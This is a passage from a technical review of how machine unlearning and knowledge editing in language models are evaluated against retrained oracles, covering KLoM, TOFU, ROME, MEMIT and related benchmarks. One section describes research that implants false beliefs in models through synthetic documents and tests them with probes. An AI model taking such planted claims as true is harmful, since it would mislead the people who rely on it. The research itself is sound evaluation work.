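Because retraining gives a different model each time, *Position* defines unlearning in terms of distributions. If $\mathcal{L}(\Theta')$ is the distribution of models that the unlearning procedure produces and $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$ the distribution that retraining produces, then approximate unlearning requires

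$$\text{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

The distance can be measured between the models' weights or between their outputs. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical, which is rarely achievable for large models.

Counting wrong answers to questions about the forget set is easier than comparing with a retrained model, but a higher count is not always better, because a retrained model would get some of the questions right. Many unlearning methods use gradient ascent, which reverses training so that each step makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. Training should stop when the model's error on each example reaches the oracle's, which may be barely higher than the original model's if the retain set contains similar examples. Without the oracle, these target errors are unknown, which Georgiev and colleagues call the missing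 targets problem. When they ran a popular method called SCRUB on an image classifier, different images reached their targets at different times, and further training then pushed many of them past their targets.

A model can also fail every question about the forget set and still benefit from having trained on it. In an example from *Position*, a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to remove that data's influence. The model might refuse the original problems but keep the general skill it gained from them. The unlearned model should lose this skill if the oracle, a model trained without the stolen data, lacks it.

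People who request deletion may not like what the oracle does. It will still give out the information if another document in the retain set contains it, and otherwise it may make something up. *Position* argues that unlearning concerns the influence of particular data, and that preventing a model from discussing a subject requires a different technique. That seems right, but it means that an unlearned model can match its oracle perfectly and still reveal the information someone asked to have deleted.

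### The KL divergence of margins

Georgiev and colleagues measure how close an unlearning method comes to retraining with the KL divergence of margins (KLoM). They designed it for image classifiers. A model's margin on an image is a number that shows how strongly it favours the correct class over the others. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Train 100 oracles on the retain set.
2. Train 100 models on the full dataset and apply the unlearning method to each.
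3. Choose an image and compute its margin under all 200 models.
4. Limit the margins to between −100 and 100, and sort the oracles' margins and the unlearned models' margins into two histograms with 20 bins.
5. Compute the KL divergence between the histograms. If a bin is empty in only one of them, give it a probability of 0.00001 there.
6. Repeat for other images from the forget set, the retain set and a validation set that no model trained on.

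The oracles' histogram serves as $P$ in the KL formula given earlier, and the unlearned models' histogram as $Q$.

If the oracles split evenly between two bins, while 90% of the unlearned models fall in one and 10% in the other, the score is 0.51. If all the oracles are in one bin and all the unlearned models in another, the score is $\ln 100{,}000 \approx 11.5$, which is close to the maximum. A single oracle in a bin with no unlearned models adds about 0.07, so even two groups of oracles would seldom score exactly zero against each other.

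KLoM's main advantage is that it specifies how a good model should behave. An earlier test, U-LiRA, measures whether an attacker can distinguish images that a model has unlearned from images it never saw. A ruined model that gives the same output for every image passes this test. Georgiev and colleagues found that gradient ascent could get a nearly perfect U-LiRA score by lowering accuracy on new images by 20%. Such a model would score badly on KLoM because the oracles classify new images well.

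By this measure, several existing methods did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. Fine-tuning on the oracle's outputs came close to full retraining with less than 5% of the computation. This has no practical use, because anyone with an oracle could deploy it, so Georgiev and colleagues fine-tuned on predictions of the oracle's outputs instead, which worked nearly as well. The predictions came from a regression on 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the data. This takes a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once and can serve many forget sets. The researchers left language models to future work.

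### Invented facts and a matched reference

In their July 2026 study, Yang and Yeung built retrained references for small language models. They used far fewer oracles than KLoM requires but examined them much more closely.

A base model was trained further on Wikipedia text mixed with four forget facts and four retain facts, each in three phrasings, to produce a "taught model" that had learned both sets. The matched reference went through the same training sequence without the forget facts. All the facts were invented, each with a made-up subject, relation and object, because a model might already know a real fact.

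Going back to the base model loses the retain facts as well as the forget facts. It would have been perfect unlearning if the training had added only the forget facts. On the retain facts, the base model's negative log-likelihood (NLL) was 6.6 nats, compared with 2.4 for the reference. NLL is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so lower is better.

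The study covered nine models from five families, with 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Five random seeds for each model gave 45 combinations, or "cells". In each cell, Yang and Yeung tried these methods at four settings each:

- Gradient ascent, combined with ordinary training on the retain facts.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO), another method that lowers the probability of the forgotten answers, with the same addition.
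- KL reversion, which trains the model to match the base model on the forget facts and the taught model on the retain facts.
- Task-vector negation, which works out how the weights change when a model learns only the forget facts, and subtracts that change.
- A mask that learns which weights in the MLPs to set to zero. It suits only some of the models, so 25 cells had 20 candidates and the other 20 had 16, for a total of 820.

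### What the trained phrasings miss

The usual way to compare an unlearned model with its oracle is to measure the KL divergence between their outputs on the phrasings that appeared in training. Yang and Yeung tested candidates that this criterion rated adequate on held-out paraphrases and found that they retained the forget facts. On average, the candidates' error on these facts was 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), which corresponds to giving the right answer about 17 times the probability.

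Much of this comes from how the methods work. Gradient ascent, NPO and KL reversion train on particular phrasings and mostly suppress only those. A screen based on held-out phrasings excluded 77% to 87% of their candidates. The mask and task-vector negation change the weights more directly. They made the model forget the facts across phrasings but damaged the retain facts more.

The screen compares the forget facts with 16 other invented facts that no model had ever learned. For each fact $i$, it subtracts the base model's error from the candidate's:

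$$\Delta_i = \text{NLL}_{\text{candidate}}(i) - \text{NLL}_{\text{base}}(i)$$

If the candidate has forgotten properly, $\Delta$ should be about as high for the forget facts as for the facts it never learned. General damage to the model raises $\Delta$ for both sets, so it can't be mistaken for forgetting. A rank test excludes a candidate whose $\Delta$ values are significantly lower for the forget facts than for the facts it never learned.

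With only four comparison facts, this screen could not have excluded any candidate. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight ranks belong to the forget facts, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. Testing 20 candidates at once requires a p-value of at most 0.0025 to exclude even the clearest case. With 16 comparison facts, there are 4,845 ways to choose the ranks, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0002, which is low enough. Of the 820 candidates, 322 passed this 16-fact version of the screen.

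### Running the reference through its own test

Yang and Yeung first planned to certify a candidate if it passed the screen and met two fixed limits. The first was an error of at most 0.5 nats on the retain facts. The second applied to a "round trip", in which they taught the candidate the forget facts again and measured its divergence from the taught model on retain facts and Wikipedia text. A candidate that had lost only the forget facts should end up close to the taught model, so this divergence also had to be at most 0.5 nats. Only three of the 820 candidates qualified.

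Failing to meet the full standard does not by itself show that an unlearning method is bad, because the retrained reference met it in only one of the 45 cells when put through the same test. The reference passed the screen in 43 cells, but it met the limit on retain facts in only 11 and the limit on the round trip in only 7.

The limits were too strict for any model trained this way. Even the taught model, which had lost nothing, met the limit on retain facts in only four cells, because its median error was 1.20 nats. Teaching it the forget facts a second time moved it by more than 0.5 nats in 31 cells. Running the oracle through the test overturned the main result here, so anyone who proposes a parity test should do the same before running any edits. The check takes little compute once the oracle exists.

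To estimate a reasonable limit, Yang and Yeung rebuilt the reference three times in one cell for each model family, since low-precision training doesn't give exactly the same result twice, even on the same data. They compared the rebuilt references on individual held-out facts and took the 90th percentile of the gaps as the family's replication noise. This noise is typically about 0.9 nats but ranges from 0.82 to 2.92. Two equally valid oracles can therefore differ in the probability they give to the right answer by a factor of about 2.3 at the low end and about 19 at the high end. These estimates are rough because they come from so few rebuilds.

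### A test scaled to the noise

The recalibrated test still requires a candidate to pass the screen, but it replaces the fixed limits with the family's replication noise. The candidate's median $\Delta$ on the forget facts must differ from the reference's by no more than this noise. Its error on the retain facts and its round-trip divergence may each exceed the taught model's by at most the noise minus a small safety margin. The test also rejects candidates that do much better than the taught model on the retain facts, since that suggests they have collapsed onto those facts.

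The 38 candidates that passed came from only 15 of the 45 cells. The mask did best, with 16 passes out of 100. About 4% of candidates passed for gradient ascent, NPO and task-vector negation, and none passed for KL reversion.

The tolerance for the Qwen family, which supplied most of the passes, was 2.92 nats, wider than the 2.82-nat gap that had revealed the flaw in the ordinary criterion. A Qwen candidate with that much remaining knowledge could therefore count as matching the oracle's level of forgetting, and only the screen, with its four forget facts, might reject it.

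Yang and Yeung also compared the candidates that different criteria would choose in those 15 cells. On held-out forget facts, the recalibrated test's choices diverged from the reference by an average of 0.80 nats, and the ordinary criterion's choices by 5.17 nats. The 5.17 is more informative, because the recalibrated test selects for closeness on this measure, which partly guarantees its low figure. On the trained phrasings the order reversed, and the recalibrated test's choices diverged by an average of 3.56 nats, compared with 1.55 for the ordinary criterion's. So even the candidates that passed the recalibrated test were far from parity on the phrasings used in training.

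*Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (Khan, Laga and Sohel, 2026) compared 234 unlearned vision-language models with retrained references and also found that the result depended on the measure. Among models that kept at least 70% accuracy on retained data, 78% moved closer to the reference's accuracy scores, but 94% moved farther from it in activation space. The activations alone are weak evidence of failure, since two retrained models can differ there too. A behavioural test gave stronger evidence. After training with shuffled answer options, unlearned models could still answer 25% of the forgotten questions when the options came in a new order, compared with 6% for the reference.

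### Recognising adequate forgetting without an oracle

The recalibrated test needs the retrained reference model, which a company that wants to avoid retraining won't have. Without it, the company can't directly measure $\tau^*$, the oracle's error on the forget facts, which is the level a candidate should reach. The company can still measure each candidate's error on the forget facts, its round-trip divergence, and errors on facts the model never learned.

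Yang and Yeung proved that, under certain assumptions, a procedure without an oracle can always choose an adequate candidate if and only if $\tau^*$ can be worked out from those measurements. Suppose two situations give identical measurements, but the oracle's error is 8 nats in one and 2 nats in the other. Because the measurements are identical, the procedure must choose the same candidate in both. The theorem assumes that no candidate is adequate in both situations, so the chosen one is inadequate in at least one of them.

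Conversely, suppose the procedure can work out $\tau^*$. It then discards every candidate whose error on the forget facts is below that level and chooses the remaining candidate with the smallest round-trip divergence. The theorem also assumes that this candidate is close to the oracle. Both assumptions are strong, as the researchers acknowledge, and the result depends heavily on them. Still, nobody can tell when a model has forgotten enough without some way to estimate what the oracle would still know.

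For an invented fact, that estimate is available because nothing in the retain set reveals the fact. The oracle should assign it about the same probability as any other invented fact it has never seen. The estimate fails when the oracle can infer the fact from the retain set. For example, if the forget set states that a novelist was born in Lisbon and the retain set contains an interview about the novelist's childhood there, the oracle will probably still answer "Lisbon" when asked for the birthplace. A test based on facts about unknown people would require much more forgetting than the oracle shows, so the oracle itself would fail.

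The headroom is the difference between the oracle's error and the taught model's error on the forget facts, and it is near zero when those facts can be inferred from the retain set. Yang and Yeung estimated it without an oracle by putting the supporting evidence in the base model's prompt and measuring how well the model then answered. In an experiment with five levels of inferability, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true headroom, though they were off by 1.7 nats on average. The estimates were good enough to detect inferable facts but did not help to choose between candidates. The method also requires finding the relevant evidence first, which would be hard in a large collection of web text.

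### TOFU

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known benchmark with a retrained oracle, but it contains inferable facts. GPT-4 invented 200 authors for the benchmark and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Maini, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models on all 200, and the task is to make these models forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. The oracle is a model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Because the authors are fictional, the pretraining data should contain nothing about them, so building the oracle takes only another round of fine-tuning.

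The benchmark's main score starts with the truth ratio, which compares wrong answers with a paraphrase of the right one:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average of } P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|} \text{ over wrong answers } \hat{a}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde{a}$ is the paraphrased right answer, and the exponents adjust for the number of tokens in each answer. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of these ratios for the unlearned model with the oracle's. Its p-value is the "forget quality", and a high value counts as success. When Maini and colleagues tried to make a model forget two authors, none of their four baseline methods reached 0.05. Some methods reached it on the larger forget sets, but the resulting models were unusable.

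A high p-value is not evidence of equivalence, which is why TOST was developed. Pooling the questions can also hide errors on individual ones.

The score also depends heavily on the wording of the answers. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove 1% of TOFU from Llama-3.1-8B. Forget quality, scored with paraphrased answers on a logarithmic scale where zero is perfect, improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet the model could still repeat original answers word for word. Scoring with the original answers gave −31.05. The model still clearly fails the test at −5.03, but the method would have appeared to produce a large improvement.

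Cho and colleagues propose a measure that uses sampled answers instead of fixed ones. It draws 100 answers to each question from both the unlearned model and the oracle, then estimates the KL divergence in both directions from the probabilities each model assigns to them. They also plot how far apart two models can be because of training randomness alone. By this measure, many unlearning methods left the model farther from the oracle than it was before unlearning.

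Many TOFU answers are also easy to guess in part. For example, the answer to a question about Carmen Montenegro's main genre repeats the author's name and most of the question before giving historical fiction. Maini and colleagues found that before training on any of the authors, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 and Phi-1.5 scored 0.44 on a measure of overlap with the right answer that runs from 0 to 1. An oracle that has learned the style of the answers from 180 other authors can score higher.

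Yang and Yeung tested their screen on TOFU with Phi-1.5. The oracle's error was only about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers, but about 8 nats on new questions it had never learned. No reasonable amount of forgetting could reach that level, so the screen rejected all 16 candidates with each of three seeds. Part of the gap may come from the choice of new questions. Unused questions about more invented authors, written in TOFU's style, might have given a much lower error.

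Comparing candidates directly with the oracle still worked. KL reversion and task-vector negation came within about 0.1 nats of it, and gradient ascent and NPO within 0.7 to 1.2. Other benchmarks make less use of an oracle or have none. *Position* notes that MUSE compares models with a retrained one to test for privacy leaks, but that its memorisation tests treat less overlap with the original text as better. RWKU and WMDP have no retrained reference, so they measure suppression.

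### Cost and the choice of oracle

Retraining is practical when the data to forget entered during fine-tuning. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, needed about ten minutes to train a model with one billion parameters on TOFU. At that speed, the 200 models for a KLoM-style comparison would take about 33 hours, plus the time for unlearning. Retraining a large model from scratch to remove a few pretraining documents is much less practical. *Position* suggests substitutes, such as a retraining study on a smaller model or the last checkpoint saved before the forget set entered training, as long as researchers explain what the substitute leaves out.

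Every forget set also needs its own oracle. TOFU has only three forget sets, but a company with a thousand separate deletion requests would need a thousand oracles. This is one reason the evidence comes from small models. In Yang and Yeung's main experiment, the largest model has 1.7 billion parameters and each forget set contains just four facts.

Even unlimited computing power would not give a single correct model to match. Retraining has a unique result only for simple problems whose loss has one minimum and curves upward everywhere around it. Neural network losses do not have this shape. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of reference distribution "somewhat arbitrary", since any procedure that ignores the forget set and produces useful models would be acceptable.

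The order of training makes the choice harder. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets, but placed the dataset to be forgotten first, second, third or last. They then applied identical unlearning to each model. The resulting drop in accuracy on maths problems varied by more than 20 percentage points with the order, and unlearning was almost always slowest when the model had learned that dataset last.

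Yu and colleagues also proved a version of this for linear regression. If two models have learned the same data in opposite orders, their weights differ by some amount $\Delta\theta_0$. After $t$ steps of gradient ascent on the forget set, the difference is

$$\Delta\theta_t = (I + M)^t\, \Delta\theta_0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $M$ depends on the forget set and the step size. Along the directions that the forget set involves, the difference grows exponentially, so the two models can't both stay close to one retrained model. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use the retain set. It also partly restates the missing targets problem, because gradient ascent without a stopping point will eventually move any model too far. The experiments are more worrying, since the models diverged within a few steps. An oracle should therefore go through the same stages of training in the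 same order as the model under test, as Yang and Yeung's does.

The starting model matters for the same reason. Lanyon and colleagues trained image classifiers with 75 different seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on each model. Selective synaptic dampening always gives the same result from the same starting model, but when the task was to forget a whole class, the edited models' accuracy on that class had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points across starting models. Retrained models typically varied much less.

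With $I$ starting models and $J$ unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance between starting models and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ is the variance between unlearning runs from the same starting model. Adding runs from the same starting model shrinks only the second term, so a method that seems to match its oracle from one starting model may still differ greatly from it when applied to another.

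## References for changing a fact

A model retrained without the relevant data can serve as the oracle for deleting a fact, but replacing a fact also requires writing new training text. To retrain a model with the Eiffel Tower in Rome, someone has to decide what the new corpus says about the Champ de Mars, why the tower was built in Rome and what stands in its place in Paris. These decisions affect what the retrained model learns, so the same edit can have several different oracles.

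Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, trace the difficulty to belief revision, the long-standing philosophical problem of how a rational agent should respond to new information. Suppose an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from a third country, so nobody can say what probability the edited model should give to Obama being American. Asking experts doesn't always help. If a newly discovered animal turns out to be a vertebrate, the probability that it is venomous should change, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. The right change also depends on what the model treated as true before the edit, so the same edit can have different correct consequences in two models.

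### What ROME and MEMIT optimise

Most editing methods avoid these questions by specifying only the new answer. Meng and colleagues used rank-one model editing (ROME) to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a memory that takes a key vector representing the subject and returns a value vector representing what the model has stored about that subject.

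ROME first computes the key $k_*$ by placing "Space Needle" after short random passages and averaging the MLP's internal activation at the name's last token. It then searches for a value $v_*$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\ln P_v(\text{Paris} \mid p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_v(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $P$ is the unedited model's distribution, and $P_v$ is the distribution when $v$ replaces the MLP's output at the last token of the name. The prompt $p$ asks for the city, and $p'$ is "Space Needle is a". The first term, which ROME averages over the random passages, rewards the new answer. The second keeps the model's general description of the Space Needle close to the original. The objective's only reference is therefore the unedited model, and neither term concerns what should follow from the move.

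The last step writes the new value into the weights:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records how keys vary and overlap in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output moves by the same vector, $v_* - Wk_*$, multiplied by

$$\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

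If this ratio is 0.1 for another landmark, that landmark's output moves a tenth as far as the Space Needle's. The formula minimizes the total squared disturbance to stored values. That is sensible if nothing else should change, but the output for a hotel next to the Space Needle may need to change too.

On CounterFact, ROME made the new answer more probable than the true one in GPT-2 XL for 100% of edits and 96.4% of paraphrases, while the score on neighbouring subjects fell by only 2.7 percentage points, to 75.4%. But the edits work in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's city doesn't change how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", and changing that completion requires a second edit. Meng and colleagues also warn that edited models produce plausible new claims that have no basis. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, the model's output credited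 him with inventing the first vaccine, though a model that had always represented Curie as a physician might have done the same.

MEMIT, described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), extends the method to many facts at once. It chooses a range of layers and, for each fact, finds a change to the activation in the last of these layers that would produce the new answer. It then adjusts the MLPs one layer at a time so that each contributes a roughly equal share of that change. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports using the original settings for GPT-J, with six layers and at most 25 optimisation steps. Making 10,000 edits took about nine hours.

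### What lenient tests concealed

Early evaluations of these methods often used teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model both the question and the right answer and checks whether it predicts each token of the answer from the tokens before it. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets "Wilhelm" wrong, it still receives the correct "Wilhelm" before predicting "Conrad". The test also stops at the end of the right answer, so the tester never sees what the model would have written next.

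Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, let edited models write their answers freely. Their benchmark, QAEdit, contains 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets. They applied six editing methods, one edit at a time, to questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with the 96.8% they give for earlier reports. ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time and MEMIT 55.2%. Harder questions explain little of the gap, because average success on CounterFact also fell from 96.5% to 55.7% when models answered freely.

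The table shows success rates, in per cent, for 3,000 QAEdit questions on Llama-3-8B as the test becomes more realistic. Each row makes one change to the test in the row above. The GRACE and WISE methods store edits in separate memory modules.

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Model continues from its own tokens, up to the right answer's length | 100.0 | 96.7 | 92.9 | 99.6 | 76.5 |
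| A language model judges the whole answer, instead of counting matching tokens | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
| Model decides when to stop | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |
| Prompt includes task instructions | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

By far the largest drop comes from letting the model generate text until it stops on its own. One model gave the target answer, "April 1st", to a question about April Fools' Day, then continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd". Yang and colleagues count such answers as failed edits. That standard suits a user who wants a correct answer, but Llama-3-8B may also ramble after correct answers that needed no edit. Comparing edited facts with facts the model already got right would show how much of the failure comes from the edit.

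Repeated editing did much more damage. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success across all methods and three models was 9.3%, and most of that came from fine-tuning, which averaged 40.5%. ROME and MEMIT succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Batching the edits didn't solve the problem. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT worked best with all 1,000 edits made at once and fine-tuning worked best with edits made one at a time, but neither reached 30%.

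Free answers still test only whether the new answer appears where it should, but the negation test by Liu and colleagues also includes questions where it should not appear. They added "not" to the question in one version and to the edit in another. For example, they edited in the fact "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" and then asked for her mother language. This second version has a clearer reference, because a model that already answers "French" has no reason to change its answer on learning that the language is not English. But on CounterFact, the edited Llama models gave the ruled-out answer 76% to 86% of the time.

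This is partly because these methods change the activation at the last token of the subject's name, which a GPT-style model processes before it reaches "is" or "is not". The edit therefore inserts the same value in both cases, and only the computation at later tokens can depend on the "not".

The true-or-false questions are weaker evidence because the correct verdict on an edited fact is always "true", so a model that called every statement true would score 100%. On MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that combine several facts, Qwen models edited with eight of the nine methods judged the new fact true only 12% to 17% of the time. The model edited with the ninth method, EMMET, judged it true 74.1% of the time but gave the new answer directly only 38.2% of the time. Liu and colleagues criticise other benchmarks for lacking negative cases, but this test also needs them.

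### An ideal Bayesian reasoner

Hase and colleagues built a synthetic dataset that let them calculate the consequences of an edit. They took people, places and other entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and specified five dependencies between relations. For example, where a person studied affects their likely occupation, and place of birth affects citizenship. They generated a 204-million-token corpus about 100,000 facts, including some deliberately false sentences, and trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on it. The model memorised more than 90% of the facts.

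The reference is a Bayesian model that learns from the same corpus by counting sentences. It starts with one imaginary observation of every possible answer, so the probability of an answer is one plus its count, divided by the total for all answers. To predict a dependent fact, it averages over the possible values of the fact that it depends on:

$$P(\text{occupation}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school})\, P(\text{school})$$

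Suppose there are only two schools, and the corpus places Arthur Green at school A eight times and at school B twice. The reference gives A a probability of $9/12 = 0.75$ and B a probability of 0.25. If 70% of A's graduates and 10% of B's are architects, the probability that Green is an architect is $0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.55$.

The reference treats an edit to B as new evidence with a stated weight, which gives an exact target for both the edited fact and the fact that depends on it. With a weight of 1,000 sentences, the probability of B rises to $1003/1012 = 0.99$, and the probability that Green is an architect should fall to 0.11. Hase and colleagues also used the smallest weight that brings the new fact to a probability of at least 0.95, which would be 168 sentences here.

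They made the edits with low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which limits how complex the change to each weight matrix can be, and used the lowest possible rank, 1, as in ROME. Across 5,000 test cases, the model's top answer on the edited fact always matched the reference's. But when an edit should have changed the dependent fact, the model gave the reference's new answer only 1% of the time. On those facts, the average gap between the model's probabilities and the reference's grew from 0.34 to 0.59. The model's predictions for facts about other subjects barely changed. The edit also failed to carry over to a restatement of the same fact. After the model was edited to say that the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University, it did not affirm a sentence stating that this was true.

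The 1% figure shows that the edit did not spread, but even a better edit might not have made this transformer match the reference. The average gap was already 0.34 before any edit, so the model was approximating Bayesian inference poorly. A transformer retrained on the corpus with 1,000 extra sentences about Green's school might also keep the old occupation, since it would still have memorised the sentences that call Green an architect. Training that model and scoring it against the same reference would separate the limits of the edit from the limits of the transformer.

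The reference also depends on the rules of its world. Its formula for a person's occupation uses only the person's school, not sentences about the person's own occupation. That is correct here because the generator draws each statement about an occupation from the distribution for the person's school. In ordinary life, learning that an architect went to a different school would hardly make us doubt that the person is an architect. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that other Bayesian models would be reasonable, and that they specified the dependencies in their model instead of inferring them from data.

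### A world of invented facts

*Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) uses no natural language at all. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as subject 125, relation 2, object 48, and the three types never share tokens. In the simplest world, 120,000 subjects each have six independent facts, and every fact has 400 possible objects. A transformer with 31 million parameters learned this world with 95% accuracy. The paper then compares full fine-tuning, LoRA and, for single edits, ROME.

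When facts were independent, all three methods could change a single fact with little damage to the rest, though ROME failed about 5% of the time. LoRA needed a rank of at least 64 to make ten different changes reliably, compared with 32 for one change. Making the model give the same object for every subject under one relation was much harder. This edit lowered accuracy on the remaining facts to between 70% and 80%, even though the model could in principle have learned one simple rule about its output and kept everything it had stored.

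In the second world, the first two relations always had the same value, so changing one should change the other. ROME changed the first relation every time but the second only 90% of the time. When the researchers overwrote the first relation for all subjects, higher-rank updates changed the second less. Full fine-tuning overwrote the first relation almost completely and left the second nearly intact. A tester who asked only about the first relation would have concluded that the information was gone.

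The third world had chains of facts, such as "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing Mary's employer should therefore change where she lives. Every method could change the employer, but the home almost never changed with it.

The training results suggest why. The model could learn only about 80,000 subjects in this world, a third fewer than in the simplest one, although the employers' locations add very little information. It therefore seems to have memorised each person's home separately instead of deriving it from the employer. If so, editing a person's employer would not change the model's answer about their home, because the model does not compute one from the other.

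Even in this world, retraining would give different oracles depending on which sentences were changed. If someone changed only the sentences about Mary's employer, the retrained model would probably still place her in Springfield, because the sentences about her home would be the same. If they changed those too, the model would give the new town. The second corpus fits Behemoth's rules better, but a method that receives only the new employer has no information about her home beyond what the model has learned.

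### The best available action

Some editors leave the model's weights unchanged and store new facts in a separate memory. For every question, they must check whether a stored edit applies. In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) built such an editor, INLAY, to measure how much it would help if this check were always right. When INLAY applies an edit, it raises the scores of the stored answer's tokens as the model generates text. When it doesn't, the output is exactly the same as the unedited model's.

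INLAY could recite the stored answer, reason from retrieved text about the new fact, or abstain and let the model answer from its own knowledge. Singh ran every available action on 1,689 questions from three datasets, and an "oracle router" then picked whichever action gave the right answer. The router chooses actions using the benchmark's answer key, so it can't correct a mistake in the key.

The oracle router and a fixed rule were each right 78.74% of the time. The rule recited the stored answer whenever possible and otherwise reasoned from the text. The two tied in all nine combinations of dataset and input format. Abstaining gave the right answer to 19 questions, but for each of them another action did too. This is because these benchmarks ask only about facts that someone has edited, so "the edit does not apply" is never the right decision. An editor could therefore match this oracle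 without being able to recognise irrelevant questions.

To test this explanation, Singh removed the relevant edit from the memory for half of the questions. Abstaining was then the only successful action on 52 questions, and the oracle router beat the fixed rule by 4.2 percentage points. A real benchmark would need questions about facts that nobody had edited, and the router's advantage on these might be larger or smaller.

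The RippleEdits benchmark tests both the consequences of an edit and other facts about the same subject that should stay the same. On Qwen2.5-7B, ROME raised the score for consequences from 4% to 16% but lowered the score for those other facts from 37% to 11%, leaving the overall score slightly below the unedited model's. Retrieving the new fact and putting it in the prompt did better than every editor on both models Singh tested, with overall scores of 40% and 44%, compared with 13% and 15% for ROME.

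### Genuine knowledge as the standard

Another standard is how a model uses facts from its original training. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model uses implanted facts the same way. It compared three methods of implanting 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B: a persuasive prompt; AlphaEdit, a recent method in the same family as ROME and MEMIT; and synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on tens of thousands of generated texts, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat the claim as true.

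The documents came from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim holds. This description can settle consequences that the claim leaves undecided. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law, the length of the year might change, and the description can state whether it does. A human still makes that choice, but the model has some information about it before the test.

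One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate the bakery's maintenance costs. They also told the model that its training had contained a falsehood, asked it to find errors in text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against the claim. AlphaEdit did poorly on all these tests. The prompt worked on indirect questions, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Models trained on documents usually kept to the claim, except when it contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but rejected it when asked to check a text for errors.

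These scores leave out answers that the judging model found ambiguous, so a method that often made the model vague could look better than it was. *Believe It or Not* reports that documents worked best when they stated the claim directly and agreed with one another, while realism mattered much less. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), training a model to accept facts given in its prompt worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still abandoned those facts under pressure more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact.

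Slocum and colleagues also compared internal states by training simple classifiers, called probes, to separate true statements from false ones using the model's activations. Probes trained on ordinary facts tended to classify claims implanted by prompting or documents as true, except for the most absurd ones.

A stricter probe had to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements, including 20 true facts that the researchers had implanted in the same way. Without those facts, the probe could have detected the synthetic documents instead of the falsehood. It still identified most of the false claims. In the document-trained model, it failed on the most plausible ones: all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the model treats a claim as false. The synthetic documents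 contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected that difference.

Genuine knowledge is a useful standard for how widely and firmly a model should apply a new fact, but it doesn't give the correct probability for each consequence. A model trained on documents could also serve as a rough reference for a quicker edit, since both can start from the same model and target the same fact. This reference would not be correct by construction, because its original training on the true fact still affects its weights, whereas a retrained oracle would have learned only the new version.

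## Matching outputs by a different route

An unlearned model can pass a test of its outputs and still hold the facts it should have lost. The same problem affects any inference from an edit's outputs to the way it works. The inference has three premises:

1. The oracle changes the model's outputs by changing a particular thing inside it, such as a variable or a stored fact.
2. The edit gives the same outputs as the oracle on the test inputs.
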